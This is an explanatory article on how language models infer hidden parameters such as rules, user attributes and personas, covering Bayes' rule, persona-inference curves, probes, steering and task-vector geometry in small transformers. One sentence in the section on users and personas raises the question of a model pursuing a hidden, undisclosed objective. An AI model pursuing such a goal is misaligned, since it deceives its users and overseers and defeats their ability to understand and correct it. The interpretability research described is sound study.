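# Latent-parameter inference as a model of how language models infer users, personas and hidden goals

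## Hidden parameters and how a context reveals them

A latent parameter is an unobserved quantity that shaped a text or sequence and that a reader can estimate from it. The number k in this small puzzle is an example:

5, 9. 3, 7. 1, 5. 2, ?

In each pair, the second number equals the first plus an unstated constant, k. All three complete pairs give k = 4, so the missing number is 6. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) uses this sequence to introduce a family of tasks in which the constant changes from one sequence to the next. Memorising that 6 follows 2 doesn't help across the family, because with k = 7 the answer would be 9. Predicting well requires estimating k in some form, and the earlier pairs are the only evidence about it.

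The amount of evidence needed to identify the rule depends on which rules are possible. The pair "5, 9" fits both "add 4" and "double and subtract 1". The second pair, "3, 7", fits only the first rule, since doubling 3 and subtracting 1 gives 5. Someone who already knew that every sequence adds a constant would have needed only one pair.

Ordinary text also has latent parameters, but they are messier. A writer's age and purpose affect their choice of words, even if the text never mentions them. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, predict text, and they would predict it better with an estimate of who is writing and why. Researchers study toy puzzles like the one above partly to learn how a model might form such an estimate.

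### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, in the puzzle, single numbers. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) defines such a model as a conditional distribution, p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), which gives the probability of every possible next token given the context, meaning all the tokens so far. To produce a text, the program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the context and repeats.

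The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which in a large model are billions of numbers. During training, an algorithm processes a large amount of text and adjusts the weights to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The weights normally stay fixed after training, but a model can still pick up a task from examples in its context, which researchers call in-context learning. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, illustrate this with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Their prompt consists of statements that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, followed by the unfinished sentence "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". In a biography, the same three words could just as well be followed by "a physicist", and the prompt contains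 no instruction to give nationalities. The two examples alone lead GPT-3 to favor a nationality, and Xie and colleagues explain this by saying that the model infers a concept the examples share.

### Bayes' rule and the prediction that follows from it

Probability theory has an exact account of what an ideal reader would do with such evidence. Write z for the latent parameter. Before reading anything, the reader gives each value of z a prior probability, p(z). Each value also makes the observed context more or less likely, and p(context | z) expresses how likely. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the probability of each value once the reader has taken the context into account:

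p(z | context) = p(context | z) × p(z) / p(context)

The denominator is the sum of p(context | z) × p(z) over all values of z. It only ensures that the posterior probabilities add up to one.

An estimate of z is not yet a prediction. For that the reader needs a second formula, which statisticians call the posterior predictive distribution:

p(next | context) = Σ p(next | z, context) × p(z | context)

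The sum runs over the values of z, weighting the prediction that would be right under each value by that value's posterior probability. In the full puzzle, "add 4" has all the posterior probability, so 6 gets a probability of 1. If the context were only "5, 9. 2, ?" and the reader thought "add 4" and "double and subtract 1" equally likely, 6 and 3 would each get a probability of one half. The context enters the formula twice, once as evidence about the rule and once to supply the 2 that the rule is applied to.

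### Two personas, with numbers

In the add-k puzzle, one or two pairs remove all doubt. A single piece of evidence about a person usually removes less. Suppose a language model may be writing in the voice of one of two personas, which are characters with their own traits and habits of speech. Persona A answers "yes" to a certain kind of question with probability 0.8, and persona B with probability 0.4. For a given persona, each answer is independent of the others. The prior probability is 0.05 for A and 0.95 for B.

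The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the probability of A divided by the probability of B. Under Bayes' rule, the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the ratio of the two likelihoods. The prior odds are 0.05 to 0.95, or 1 to 19. A "yes" is twice as likely from A as from B (0.8 against 0.4), so each "yes" doubles the odds. The predictive formula then gives the chance of another "yes" as 0.8 times the posterior probability of A plus 0.4 times the posterior probability of B.

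| "Yes" answers so far | Odds, A to B | Posterior for A | Predicted chance of another "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 19 | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 2 : 19 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 4 : 19 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 8 : 19 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 16 : 19 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 32 : 19 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 64 : 19 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 256 : 19 | 0.93 | 0.77 |

The first "yes" raises the posterior for A by less than five percentage points, while the fifth raises it by seventeen and carries it past one half. Yet every "yes" doubles the odds of A. The increases differ because doubling the odds changes the probability only slightly when the odds are 1 to 19, much more when they are close to even, and very little again once A is nearly certain. An observer who saw only the predictions might wrongly suspect that something special happened around the fourth or fifth answer. A "no" lowers the posterior for A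 because it is three times as likely from B (0.6 against 0.2). A single "no" after five "yes" answers would reduce it from 0.63 to 0.36.

Real language models show a curve of this shape. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small Meta model, up to 128 questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?", each answered as a particular persona would answer it. The probability that the model's next answer would also fit the persona rose slowly, then fast, and then levelled off. To match the curve, the researchers split the logarithm of the posterior odds into a prior part and an evidence part, as in the table, but the evidence had to grow more slowly than the number of examples. The hundredth "yes" therefore counts for less than the first in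 the model, whereas the ideal calculation weights them equally. Their predictions correlated with the model's probabilities at 0.98 on data held out from the fit. This result is impressive, but the equation has four adjustable constants and describes averages over many questions. It is good evidence about the shape of the behaviour and much weaker evidence that the network carries out Bayes' rule step by step.

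Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023) point out in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* that a model could select the most probable hypothesis and predict from that alone, instead of averaging over all of them. In the persona example, the predicted chance of "yes" would then stay at 0.4 through four answers and jump to 0.8 at the fifth. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models sequences of coin flips that repeated a short pattern, such as heads, tails, tails. With little context the models continued with random-looking flips, and with more they switched sharply to repeating the pattern. Bigelow and colleagues treat these S-shaped curves as a sign of selection. This interpretation calls for some caution, because plain averaging also produces an S-shaped curve, as the table shows. Only the steepness of the curve could distinguish the two explanations, and steepness also depends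 on how much each new flip weighs as evidence.

### Looking inside: hidden states, probes and steering

The discussion so far covers only a model's inputs and outputs. A model could make the right predictions without representing anything like a posterior over z, so researchers have to examine its internals to find out whether it has one.

Most current language models are transformers, networks that process text through a stack of layers. At each position in the text, the network keeps a vector, a long list of numbers that every layer updates. The vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) describes the standard computation. Each layer makes two additions to the vector. One comes from attention, which brings in information from the current and earlier positions.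 The other comes from a feed-forward network, which uses only the vector at that position. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities.

In the number puzzle, then, the vector at the final "2" starts out with little information beyond that 2 itself. Any information about k that the model uses there must come from the earlier pairs through attention. The model can also settle on an answer before the last layer. Lombardo and colleagues studied eight models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights, training a separate readout for each layer to guess the model's eventual prediction. Over roughly the first fifth of the layers, the share of positions where the readout's top guess matched that prediction rose from 20% to 35%.

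Such readouts are closely related to probes, which Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, describes as classifiers or regressors trained to predict a quantity from a model's hidden states. To probe for k, one would run the model on many sequences with known values of k, save the hidden states from some layer, fit a simple regression from those vectors to k, and test it on new sequences. If the regression predicts k well, the vectors contain information about k in an easily readable form. Garg warns that a good score may be hard to interpret because the input may already give the quantity away. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, add that a probe can succeed on information that the network never uses.

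Testing whether the model uses this information requires an intervention. In steering, researchers add a vector to the model's hidden state as it runs and observe how the output changes. The hidden state v becomes v + m·d, where d is a direction and m is the strength of the push. Researchers often compute d by taking the average hidden state over texts that show some trait and subtracting the average over texts that do not. In the 2025 account by Bigelow and colleagues, steering towards a persona adds a constant to its log odds regardless of the context, as changing the prior would. In the two-persona example, a push that doubled the odds for A would have the same effect as one extra "yes".

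Andreas tried both kinds of test on a toy problem that resembles the two personas. In this problem, an encyclopedia has three types of author. Some believe a set of propositions 𝒜, others believe a different set ℬ, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has one author, and its text doesn't state the author's type. Andreas generated 10,000 such articles of ten propositions each and trained a small recurrent language model on them. This type of model predates the transformer and updates a hidden state as it processes each token. A linear probe on the hidden state at the fifth token identified the author's type in 98% of new articles.

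That score is probably close to the highest possible. If each token is one proposition and the two sets are equally large and do not overlap, an author who believes everything will open with five propositions from a single set one time in sixteen, and will then be indistinguishable from a one-sided author. Such articles make up about 2% of the total. Andreas then intervened by replacing the network's initial hidden state with the average state from articles by 𝒜-believers, which is a blunter change than adding a vector. The network then produced text of that type 89% of the time. So the hidden state held information about the author, and changing it changed whose views the text expressed, even though the training data had no author labels.

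Transformers trained on artificial data give similar results. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) were able to read from transformers' activations the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states of the process that generated the data. Other researchers have located an estimate of k in small transformers trained on add-k sequences.

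### From k to people

The latent parameters that matter in practice are harder to pin down than k. Some are attributes of the user. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines a user model as the set of inferences a language model makes about its user, and tests, for example, which gender a model infers for someone who has mentioned only a taste for the gym and heavy weights. Others are personas. A prompt can imply that the speaker is a psychopath, a scientist or the Assistant, a chatbot's default character, and the model's continuation will differ accordingly. Finally, z can be an intention, or what someone wants. Andreas argues that language models sometimes infer partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced a text. A similar question arises about a hidden objective, a goal that a model itself pursues and does not disclose.

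These cases overlap. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026), for example, uses a scheme of 13 user attributes that includes truth-seeking intent as well as gender and education.

Bayes' rule doesn't require z to be a number, so the two formulas apply to a user's age or purpose just as they do to k. In an add-k experiment, the researcher picks k, knows every value it could have taken, and can compute the exact posterior for any context, then compare the model's hidden states with it. By contrast, nobody can write down the probability of a paragraph given that its author is 60 years old, let alone given that its author means harm, and for some intentions even the list of possible values is unclear. It is therefore an open question whether experiments with a known k can teach us how a language model estimates users, personas and intentions, and the answer may differ among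 the three.

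## How small transformers represent a hidden rule

When researchers choose the hidden parameter themselves, they can define exactly what it means for a transformer to represent it. In the add-k puzzle, a transformer that represents k should meet three requirements. First, some part of its hidden state should vary with k, whatever the other numbers in the context are. Second, while the context leaves several values of k possible, that part should reflect how probable each one is. Third, if researchers overwrite that part with the version for another value of k, the model should answer as though the context had pointed to that value. A network can meet one of these requirements and fail the others. Add-k experiments can test the first and third, but they are poorly suited to testing the second because a single pair of numbers removes nearly all the uncertainty.

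### Add-k in a two-layer network

*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* uses a two-layer transformer for the puzzle, with one attention head per layer and hidden states 128 numbers long. In the basic experiment, the inputs are the integers from 0 to 99. Each integer is a separate token, so the network has no information at the start that 7 comes between 6 and 8. The training sequences use a fixed set of offsets that starts at 1 and goes up in steps of 3, so a set of four is 1, 4, 7 and 10. The network receives four complete pairs and has to complete a fifth. With 4, 8 or 16 offsets, its accuracy is close to 100%.

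To find where k appears, the researchers took 200 sequences for each of two offsets and compared the vectors that the second layer's attention produces at the last position. Vectors from the same offset pointed in similar directions, even though the sequences contained different numbers. The researchers then trained linear probes at several points in the network. The offset became clearly readable after the second layer's attention, and the answer became readable in the feed-forward network that follows it. In the "add 4" puzzle, the position of the final 2 would therefore hold information about the offset, 4, before it held information about the answer, 6. Plausibly, the first layer brings the 5 to the position of the 9, where the two numbers together determine k, and the second layer's attention carries k to the end of the sequence.

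For each offset, the researchers averaged these vectors over its 200 sequences to get a task vector. Averaging cancels most of what depends on the particular numbers. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, showed that the task vectors lie almost exactly on a straight line, with the offsets in order of size. Whether there were 4, 8 or 16 offsets, a single direction accounted for more than 99.9% of the variance, although 16 vectors could have spread out over 15 dimensions. The model was trained only to predict the next number, so the line is a by-product of learning the task.

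To test whether the rest of the network uses this representation, the researchers steered the network with a blend of the task vectors for the smallest and largest offsets, (1 − f)·t₁ + f·t₂, with f between 0 and 1. If those offsets are 1 and 46, as in a set of sixteen, a blend with f = 1/3 should make the network add 16. The steered network usually ranked the answer for the blended offset first, and almost always ranked it in the top three.

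With 32 offsets spaced 1 apart, however, the task vectors did not lie on a straight line. They formed a small helix, with the odd and even offsets on separate arcs, and accuracy reached only about 90%. Two components held 84% of the variance and three held 96%. Earlier work also found numbers on a helix in large language models doing addition. The experiment changed both the number of offsets and their spacing, so it is unclear which caused the curve. The helix may also belong to a half-learned solution. Either way, a probe that assumes a straight line could miss part of what a network encodes about a number.

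### Circles and rectangles

In another experiment from the same paper, the sequences consist of points in the plane instead of numbers. Each sequence moves along a circle around the origin, and the hidden parameter is the radius, which lies between 1 and 4. The starting angle, step sizes and direction of travel also vary between sequences. The researchers trained networks on 16, 32 or 64 radii and computed task vectors for 24 evenly spaced radii. The vectors fell on a smooth curve in order of radius. Two components explained 97.05%, 96.44% and 93.68% of the variance for networks trained on 16, 32 and 64 radii, respectively.

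A radius is a single number, but the task vectors for different radii lie along a bent curve, so it takes two components to describe them. Clockwise and anticlockwise sequences occupied two separate curves. In a further task, the points ran around rectangles with two hidden side lengths. The task vectors then spread over a surface, and two components captured 92% of their variance. The arrangement of the vectors therefore matches the arrangement of the parameters fairly well. The vectors could also be used to steer the model's predictions. When the researchers blended the task vectors for the smallest and largest circles, the predicted point's distance from the origin came closest to the blended radius.

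These results are better evidence about how a network encodes a value than about how it infers one. A single point on a circle centered at the origin determines the radius r, just as one pair determines k, so neither task can show what the hidden state contains while two or three values are still possible.

### Tasks in which evidence accumulates

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers on three tasks in which evidence builds up gradually. The simplest uses three six-sided dice with different biases. Each sequence lists rolls of one die, and the network has to predict the next roll. In the second task, the sequences are Markov chains, in which the probability of each symbol depends on the one before it. These probabilities are set by a six-by-six table, and the network has to work out which of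 three tables a sequence follows. The third task is linear regression. The context contains pairs of an input vector x and a number y, where y equals x·w plus noise and w is one of three hidden lists of six weights. The networks for dice and Markov chains have six layers, and the one for regression has sixteen. All have hidden states of 128 numbers. Training takes between ten minutes and an hour on one graphics card.

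For all three tasks the researchers can calculate the exact posterior. With equally probable dice, it is

p(die k | rolls) = Lₖ / (L₁ + L₂ + L₃)

where Lₖ is the product of the probabilities that die k gives to each of the rolls. Suppose the three dice land on six with probability 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first two rolls are both sixes. The products are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and the posterior is 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The right prediction for a third six is the weighted average of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which comes to 0.53.

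The next step is to say what a hidden state would look like if it contained these three probabilities. Yan and colleagues define the task vector θₖ as the average hidden state over long sequences from task k, minus the average over all tasks. They compute one at each layer from about a thousand sequences per task, using late positions, where the posterior is close to certain. The three vectors sum to zero, so they form the corners of a triangle in a plane. The central equation is

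h ≈ μ + β₁θ₁ + β₂θ₂ + β₃θ₃ + ν

Here h is the hidden state at some position, μ is the average hidden state at that position over all sequences, and ν is a vector that depends only on the current token. The coefficients β are nonnegative and sum to one. After the two sixes, a network that tracks the posterior should have a hidden state close to μ + 0.78θ₁ + 0.20θ₂ + 0.02θ₃ + ν, which is inside the triangle, near the first corner. The hidden state should start at the centre, before any evidence, and move into one of the corners over a long sequence.

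Stated most exactly, "the model represents the parameter" means that the hidden state at some layer contains an average of fixed vectors, one for each possible value of the parameter, weighted by the posterior probabilities of those values.

### Four properties, tested in turn

Yan and colleagues split the equation into four properties. The weakest is long-context stability, which means that late in a sequence the hidden state depends only on the task and the current token, not on the details of earlier tokens. They measured how much of the variance among hidden states remains once the task and the current token are fixed. At the last position, depending on the layer, it was 0.4% to 2.5% for dice, 0.5% to 7.1% for Markov chains, and 4.0% to 8.4% for regression. These low figures are weaker evidence of stability in the earliest layers, because there, at least in the Markov network, the hidden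 state mostly reflects the current token and the task adds very little.

The second property, decoupling, requires the contributions of task and token to be additive. The vector for "the last symbol was a 6" should be the same whichever task produced the 6. If task and token interacted strongly, the equation would not hold. For dice, the interaction never exceeded 1.3% of the variance that task and token explain together. For regression, it rose to about 12% in the late layers. For Markov chains, it stayed below 2% in the first three layers, then climbed to 12.5%, 42% and 51% in the last three.

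The rise occurs because the next symbol in a Markov chain depends on the combination of table and current symbol, so a layer that prepares the prediction has to contain something specific to that combination. The next roll of a die doesn't depend on the current one, and the dice network shows no such rise. Yan and colleagues tested this explanation on the Markov network by adding the model's own output scores as a third factor. Task, token and output scores together explained 92% to 97% of the variance at every layer, and the scores accounted for nearly all of the late interaction. The task made its largest separate contribution in the third and fourth of the six layers. As with add-k, information about the rule comes first and information about the answer dominates later. In the final layer, the prediction partly obscures the rule.

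The third property, finite-context interpolation, requires the equation to hold throughout the sequence, including the early part where the evidence is mixed. The researchers fitted the three coefficients to each hidden state and measured how well the blend reproduced it. The fit explained nearly all the variance in most layers and positions, but only 60% and 52% in the last two layers of the Markov network, for the reason just given.

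The fourth and strongest property, posterior alignment, requires each βₖ to match the exact posterior probability of task k, which a good fit alone doesn't guarantee. If this property holds, the other three follow, at least for long contexts. In all three tasks, the average coefficients closely followed the posterior as the context grew. In the fourth layer of the Markov network, the layer studied most closely, the coefficients explained 98% of the variance in the posterior on held-out data. They also gave the same most probable table as the posterior at practically every position.

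That last figure is a weak test. When Yan and colleagues replaced the task vectors with random vectors of the same length, the largest coefficient still identified the most probable table 72% of the time, but the coefficients explained only 16% of the variance in the posterior. The explained variance is therefore a far better test of whether an encoding is real or accidental.

The triangle might also be an artifact of how the researchers sorted the sequences, since they used labels the network never received. They therefore tried a method without labels, which removes the effect of the current token from the hidden states, finds the main directions of variation and sorts the states into three clusters. Each cluster contained sequences from a single table, and the coefficients again explained 98% of the variance in the posterior. The triangle is therefore a feature of the network's hidden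 states, and the labels are needed only to name its corners.

These results concern the dice, tables and weights seen in training. They also rely on the fact that, once the task is known, the current token is enough to predict the next. The equation does not hold for a language of nested brackets, where the next symbol can depend on a much earlier one.

### Overwriting the mixture

Yan and colleagues tested whether the rest of the network uses the posterior in the hidden state. They picked random weights for the three tasks, say 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and replaced the part of the hidden state that lies in the plane of the triangle with the corresponding blend. They left everything outside that plane unchanged and ran the remaining layers. If the network uses the posterior, the output should match the prediction of an ideal observer whose posterior is those weights, regardless of what the context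 contained.

For dice and Markov chains, the researchers measured the mismatch as KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The intervention removed about three quarters of the mismatch, reducing it from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains. For regression, the typical error (the root mean squared error, or RMSE) fell from 2.8 to 1.1. That is still large, because y has a standard deviation of about 2.5 given how the researchers generated the tasks.

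Further tests on the Markov network showed that the corners themselves matter. Random vectors of the right length barely helped, with a mismatch of 0.223 against 0.231 without any intervention. More revealing is what happened when the researchers kept the correct plane and moved or reassigned the corners within it:

| Corners used for steering | Mismatch with the target prediction (KL divergence) |
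|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.233 |
| Correct corners | 0.062 |
| All corners rotated by 30° | 0.075 |
| All corners rotated by 60° | 0.112 |
| Two corners swapped | 0.143 |
| All three corners assigned to the wrong table | 0.198 |

Yan and colleagues conclude that steering depends on assigning each corner correctly, since the plane is the same in every case. The figures support this, although even with every corner wrong, the mismatch ended slightly lower than with no intervention. This is probably because a network without intervention often assigns nearly all the probability to one table, which is a poor match for a random mixture, so any blend makes the output less confidently wrong.

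The coin-flip experiments with GPT-3.5 raised the question of whether a model averages over hypotheses or selects the most probable one. The intervention tests this in the small Markov network. Aiming for the mixture of tables gave a mismatch of 0.062, while aiming for the single most probable table gave 0.092. The gap looks modest because one table often dominates a random mixture. Near the corners of the triangle, where this happens, selection does about as well as blending. In the middle, where the tables have similar weights, the error from selection grows sharply while the error from blending stays low. The later layers of this network therefore average over the tables, but this result doesn't show whether a large language model does the same.

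The add-k and dice results suggest two ways to read a blend of vectors: as an intermediate value or as uncertainty between two values. In the add-k network, blending the vectors for "add 1" and "add 46" makes the network add a number in between. In the dice network, a blend of two corners represents uncertainty about which die is in use. Predictions of the next roll can't separate the two readings, because an even guess between two dice gives the same probabilities as one die with their average face probabilities. Predictions in add-k can, because an uncertain network should divide its probability between two answers and give none to the numbers in between. The same ambiguity would affect any attribute that comes in degrees. A hidden state halfway between the averages for 20-year-old and 60-year-old writers might encode an estimate of 40 or an even chance of 20 and 60.

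### How a transformer could compute the estimate

The triangle describes where the posterior ends up, but not how the network computes it. For dice, the arithmetic is simple. The logarithm of Lₖ is a sum over the six faces, where each term is the number of times a face has come up times the logarithm of its probability under die k. An attention head that weights all positions equally gives the frequency of each face, and multiplying by the context length turns these frequencies into counts. Training can store the log probabilities for the three dice in the weights as constants. The network then has what it needs to score each die, and normalising the scores gives the posterior.

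A transformer can also turn the posterior into a prediction. Yan and colleagues prove that if the hidden states at some layer follow their equation exactly, then under some further conditions two additional layers can approximate the ideal prediction arbitrarily closely. One layer looks up the right prediction for each pair of task and token and mixes these predictions in proportion to the coefficients. With three tasks and six tokens, this takes eighteen units in the feed-forward network. The other layer converts the mixture into the scores from which the transformer computes its probabilities. The theorem proves only that suitable weights exist, so experiments are needed to show whether training produces something similar.

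*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) proposes that the first layer sets up a frame that holds the competing hypotheses, the following layers eliminate those that don't fit the context, and the last layers refine the probabilities. The main evidence comes from removing attention heads one at a time. Removing one particular head in the first layer was unusually damaging, whereas many later heads were partly interchangeable. This shows that the network depends on that first-layer head, but it is weaker evidence about what the head computes.

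The same paper also trained a transformer on 20-token sequences from a process with hidden states, then ran it on sequences of 30 and 50 tokens. The uncertainty of its predictions matched the exact value almost perfectly up to position 20. After that, the error grew smoothly, with no jump at the training length. The paper takes this as a sign that the network applies the same update at every position instead of having memorised sequences of one length. That inference is reasonable, but the paper compared only how uncertain the predictions were, and two quite different predictions can be equally uncertain.

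*Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) gives the most explicit account. In its task, each new token depends on just one of the last few tokens, chosen at random. If there are two candidates, for example, the new token might depend on the one immediately before it 70% of the time and on the one before that 30% of the time. These percentages are the hidden parameter, and they change from sequence to sequence. A table of which tokens tend to follow which stays the same, so the network can learn it in training and store it in its weights. The network isn't shown which earlier token each new one depended on, so it has to estimate the percentages from the sequence alone.

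Suppose B follows A with probability 0.6 and follows C with probability 0.2, and the sequence contains C, A, B. The B could have come from the A at lag 1 or from the C at lag 2. If both lags are equally probable beforehand, lag 1 gets 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75 of the responsibility and lag 2 gets 0.25. The network can repeat this calculation for every token and average the results. Write r₁ and r₂ for the two averages. The estimated weight of lag 1 is then

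exp(c·r₁) / (exp(c·r₁) + exp(c·r₂))

where c is a constant that controls how strongly the estimate responds to the evidence. If the averages are 0.6 and 0.4 and c is 5, the estimated weights are 0.73 and 0.27.

This formula is one step of mirror descent, starting from equal weights. Mirror descent is an optimisation method suited to quantities that must stay positive and sum to one. Each step multiplies every weight by an exponential factor, which is larger for weights whose increase would improve the fit to the data more, and then rescales the weights to sum to one.

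D'Angelo and Flammarion show how a three-layer transformer with one attention head per layer and no feed-forward networks can do the calculation exactly. In the first layer, the attention from each token to earlier tokens equals their shares of the responsibility. The second layer averages these shares over the sequence. In the third layer, the attention from the last position equals the estimated weights of the lags, and the output stage applies the stored table to the tokens at those lags.

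They also prove how the result relates to Bayes' rule. To predict the next token here, an ideal observer needs only the posterior mean of each weight (its average value under the posterior). When there is little evidence and c has the right value, the change that one step of mirror descent makes to the weights matches the change in their posterior means to first order. The two diverge as evidence accumulates. Taking more steps doesn't fully fix this, because running the method until it converges gives the weights that fit the sequence best, ignoring any remaining uncertainty. Stopping after a few steps comes closer to the posterior mean.

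D'Angelo and Flammarion trained three-layer networks from scratch on sequences of 64 to 1,984 tokens, and the networks learned much the same solution as the hand-built version. They predicted about as well as that version, close to the ideal for short sequences and noticeably worse for long ones. Their attention patterns also matched the construction, and the first layer's weights resembled the table that generated the data. These internal similarities and the shared weakness on long sequences are much stronger evidence than agreement on predictions alone. The evidence for five-layer networks is weaker. They predicted about as accurately as two steps of mirror descent, but the researchers compare only performance and leave open whether the method is the same.

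The setting differs from ordinary language modelling. The researchers left out feed-forward networks to keep each step easy to interpret, and they trained on squared error instead of the usual loss. They also trained only on the last token of each sequence, because the best value of c depends on the sequence length and the network can store only one value. The result therefore shows that attention can carry out this kind of inference and that training can find it under favourable conditions. It also complicates the definition of representing a parameter. A network that takes one step of mirror descent estimates the hidden weights and bases its predictions on them, but over long sequences its estimate drifts away from the exact posterior. A network can therefore meet the first and third requirements while meeting the second only approximately.

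### What the exact posterior makes possible

Researchers can detect such a drift only because they can calculate what the estimate should have been. Without the exact posterior, they would have to rely mostly on predictions, which can agree even when the underlying estimates differ. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) illustrates this with a regression problem that has two unknown weights, where the only observation is that they add up to about 1. Under one prior, the posterior for each weight is a single hump centred on 0.5. Under another prior, which favours weights of exactly zero, one weight is probably near 1 and the other near 0, but it's unclear which is which. In both cases, the average of each weight is 0.5 and the average difference between them is 0. But the first posterior puts most of its probability on differences near 0, while the second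 puts it near 1 and −1, so comparing average predictions would miss the disagreement.

Aswadi and colleagues recover a transformer's implied posterior from the way it continues a sequence. They trained a network on coin flips, coded as ones and zeros, where the coin's bias was equally likely to take any value. They then gave it 32 flips that contained five ones, had it generate many long continuations, and calculated the share of ones in each completed sequence. Each share is one draw from the posterior that the network's behaviour implies. The draws closely matched the exact posterior, whose mean is 6/34, or about 0.18. The same procedure recovers the implied prior when it starts from an empty context, and that prior also matched the one used in training. The method tests whether the network combines a prior with evidence correctly, which a single prediction cannot do, but it doesn't show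 where in the network the estimate is stored.

None of this carries over easily to ordinary text. The coin method works because the order of the flips doesn't matter and a long enough sequence reveals the coin's bias. Word order does matter, and no formula turns a long continuation into the age of its author. Interventions are also harder to judge. In the dice experiment, every blend of corners has one correct output, so Yan and colleagues could measure how far the network fell short of it. If someone pushes a language model's hidden state towards "older writer", they can check whether the text sounds older, but they can't calculate how much older it should sound.

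Perhaps the greatest loss in moving from the dice network to a language model is the ability to check whether uncertainty is justified. When the dice network's hidden state lies halfway between two corners, researchers can compare it with the exact posterior to tell whether the rolls were ambiguous or the network failed to use them. They have no exact posterior for a language model, so when a probe gives even odds that a writer is over 40, they can't tell whether the text is ambiguous or the model failed to use it. Yan and colleagues ran into this limit when they looked for the same triangle among three personas in a language model, and they describe the evidence from that test as qualitative.

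## Recognising a familiar rule and working out a new one

Inferring the rule behind a sequence can mean recognising a familiar rule or working out a new one. A network trained on rolls of three dice can compare new rolls with each of the three and recognise the die in use. If someone rolls a fourth die, the network has to estimate its probabilities from the rolls, because no die from its training will match.

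A network's predictions show whether it is recognising a familiar rule or working out a new one. Suppose three familiar dice land on six with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a new die does so with probability 0.45. After a thousand rolls of the new die, a predictor that considers only the familiar dice will have settled on whichever fits the rolls best, so it will give a six a probability of 0.6, 0.3 or 0.1. More rolls will make it more certain of a wrong die. A predictor that estimates the probability from the rolls will be close to 0.45.

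### Two ideal predictors

Yan and colleagues use this contrast to classify networks. They compare each network's predictions with those of two ideal predictors, which both follow Bayes' rule but start from different priors. One divides its prior among the training tasks, and they call its way of working Bayesian task retrieval. The other spreads its prior over every possible task, and they call this extrapolative task learning. For a six-sided die, when every set of face probabilities is equally likely beforehand, the second predictor reduces to a short formula:

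p(six | rolls) = (number of sixes + 1) / (number of rolls + 6)

After two sixes in two rolls, the formula gives 3/8, or about 0.38, whereas retrieval among the three dice above gives 0.53. The formula uses only a running count, with no information about the training dice. For Markov chains, the same formula applies to the symbols that have followed the current one. For regression, the equivalent is ridge regression, a standard way of fitting weights that pulls them towards zero.

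In these experiments, three main tasks supply 90% of the training sequences, and a varying number of further tasks share the other 10%. Yan and colleagues measure how far the trained network's predictions are from each ideal and take the logarithm of the ratio. A negative score means that the network is closer to retrieval, and a positive score means that it is closer to learning the task from the context. The scores for Markov chains, where each task is a table, were as follows:

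| Further tables in training | Score when they share 10% of the data | Score when each table's share of the data stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −4.15 | −1.28 |
| 16 | −2.99 | −1.63 |
| 64 | −1.45 | −1.45 |
| 256 | +0.90 | −0.56 |
| 1,024 | +2.99 | not possible |

In the middle column, the change comes at roughly 150 tables. The number was higher in wider networks, rising from about 32 tables with hidden states of 32 numbers to about 390 with hidden states of 512. This fits the obvious explanation that the network runs out of room to memorise the tables, although the change came at every width.

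More tables also meant less training data for each. In the right-hand column, Yan and colleagues kept each table's share constant, and the network kept retrieving even with 256 tables. They conclude that the drop in data per task causes the change. Another of their runs suggests that the number of tables also has some effect of its own. When 1,024 tables shared 80% of the data, each got as much as it would if 128 tables shared 10%, which is close to the point of balance in the middle column. But the score was +1.75, clearly on the side of learning from context.

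The change also came at fewer tables when the rules were more complex. In a version with eight symbols, it came at about 360 tables when each symbol depended on the previous one, about 70 when each depended on the previous two, and about 10 when each depended on the previous three.

### An earlier threshold, in modular arithmetic

*Learning to grok* (He, Doshi and colleagues, 2024) had already reported such a threshold with a different puzzle. Its sequences consist of triples x, y, z, where z is the remainder when ax + by is divided by 29. The hidden numbers a and b stay the same throughout a sequence. The researchers trained on some of the 841 possible rules and tested on others. They also withheld some pairs of x and y, so that they could test new rules separately from new questions about familiar rules.

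Six-layer networks ended up in one of four states. Some could answer only the questions they had trained on. Some could also answer new questions under familiar rules, and others could also answer familiar questions under new rules. The most capable could answer new questions under new rules. Networks needed about 256 training rules to succeed with new ones. When this ability appeared, accuracy on the training rules fell, which He and colleagues interpret as a switch from a memorised list to a general method.

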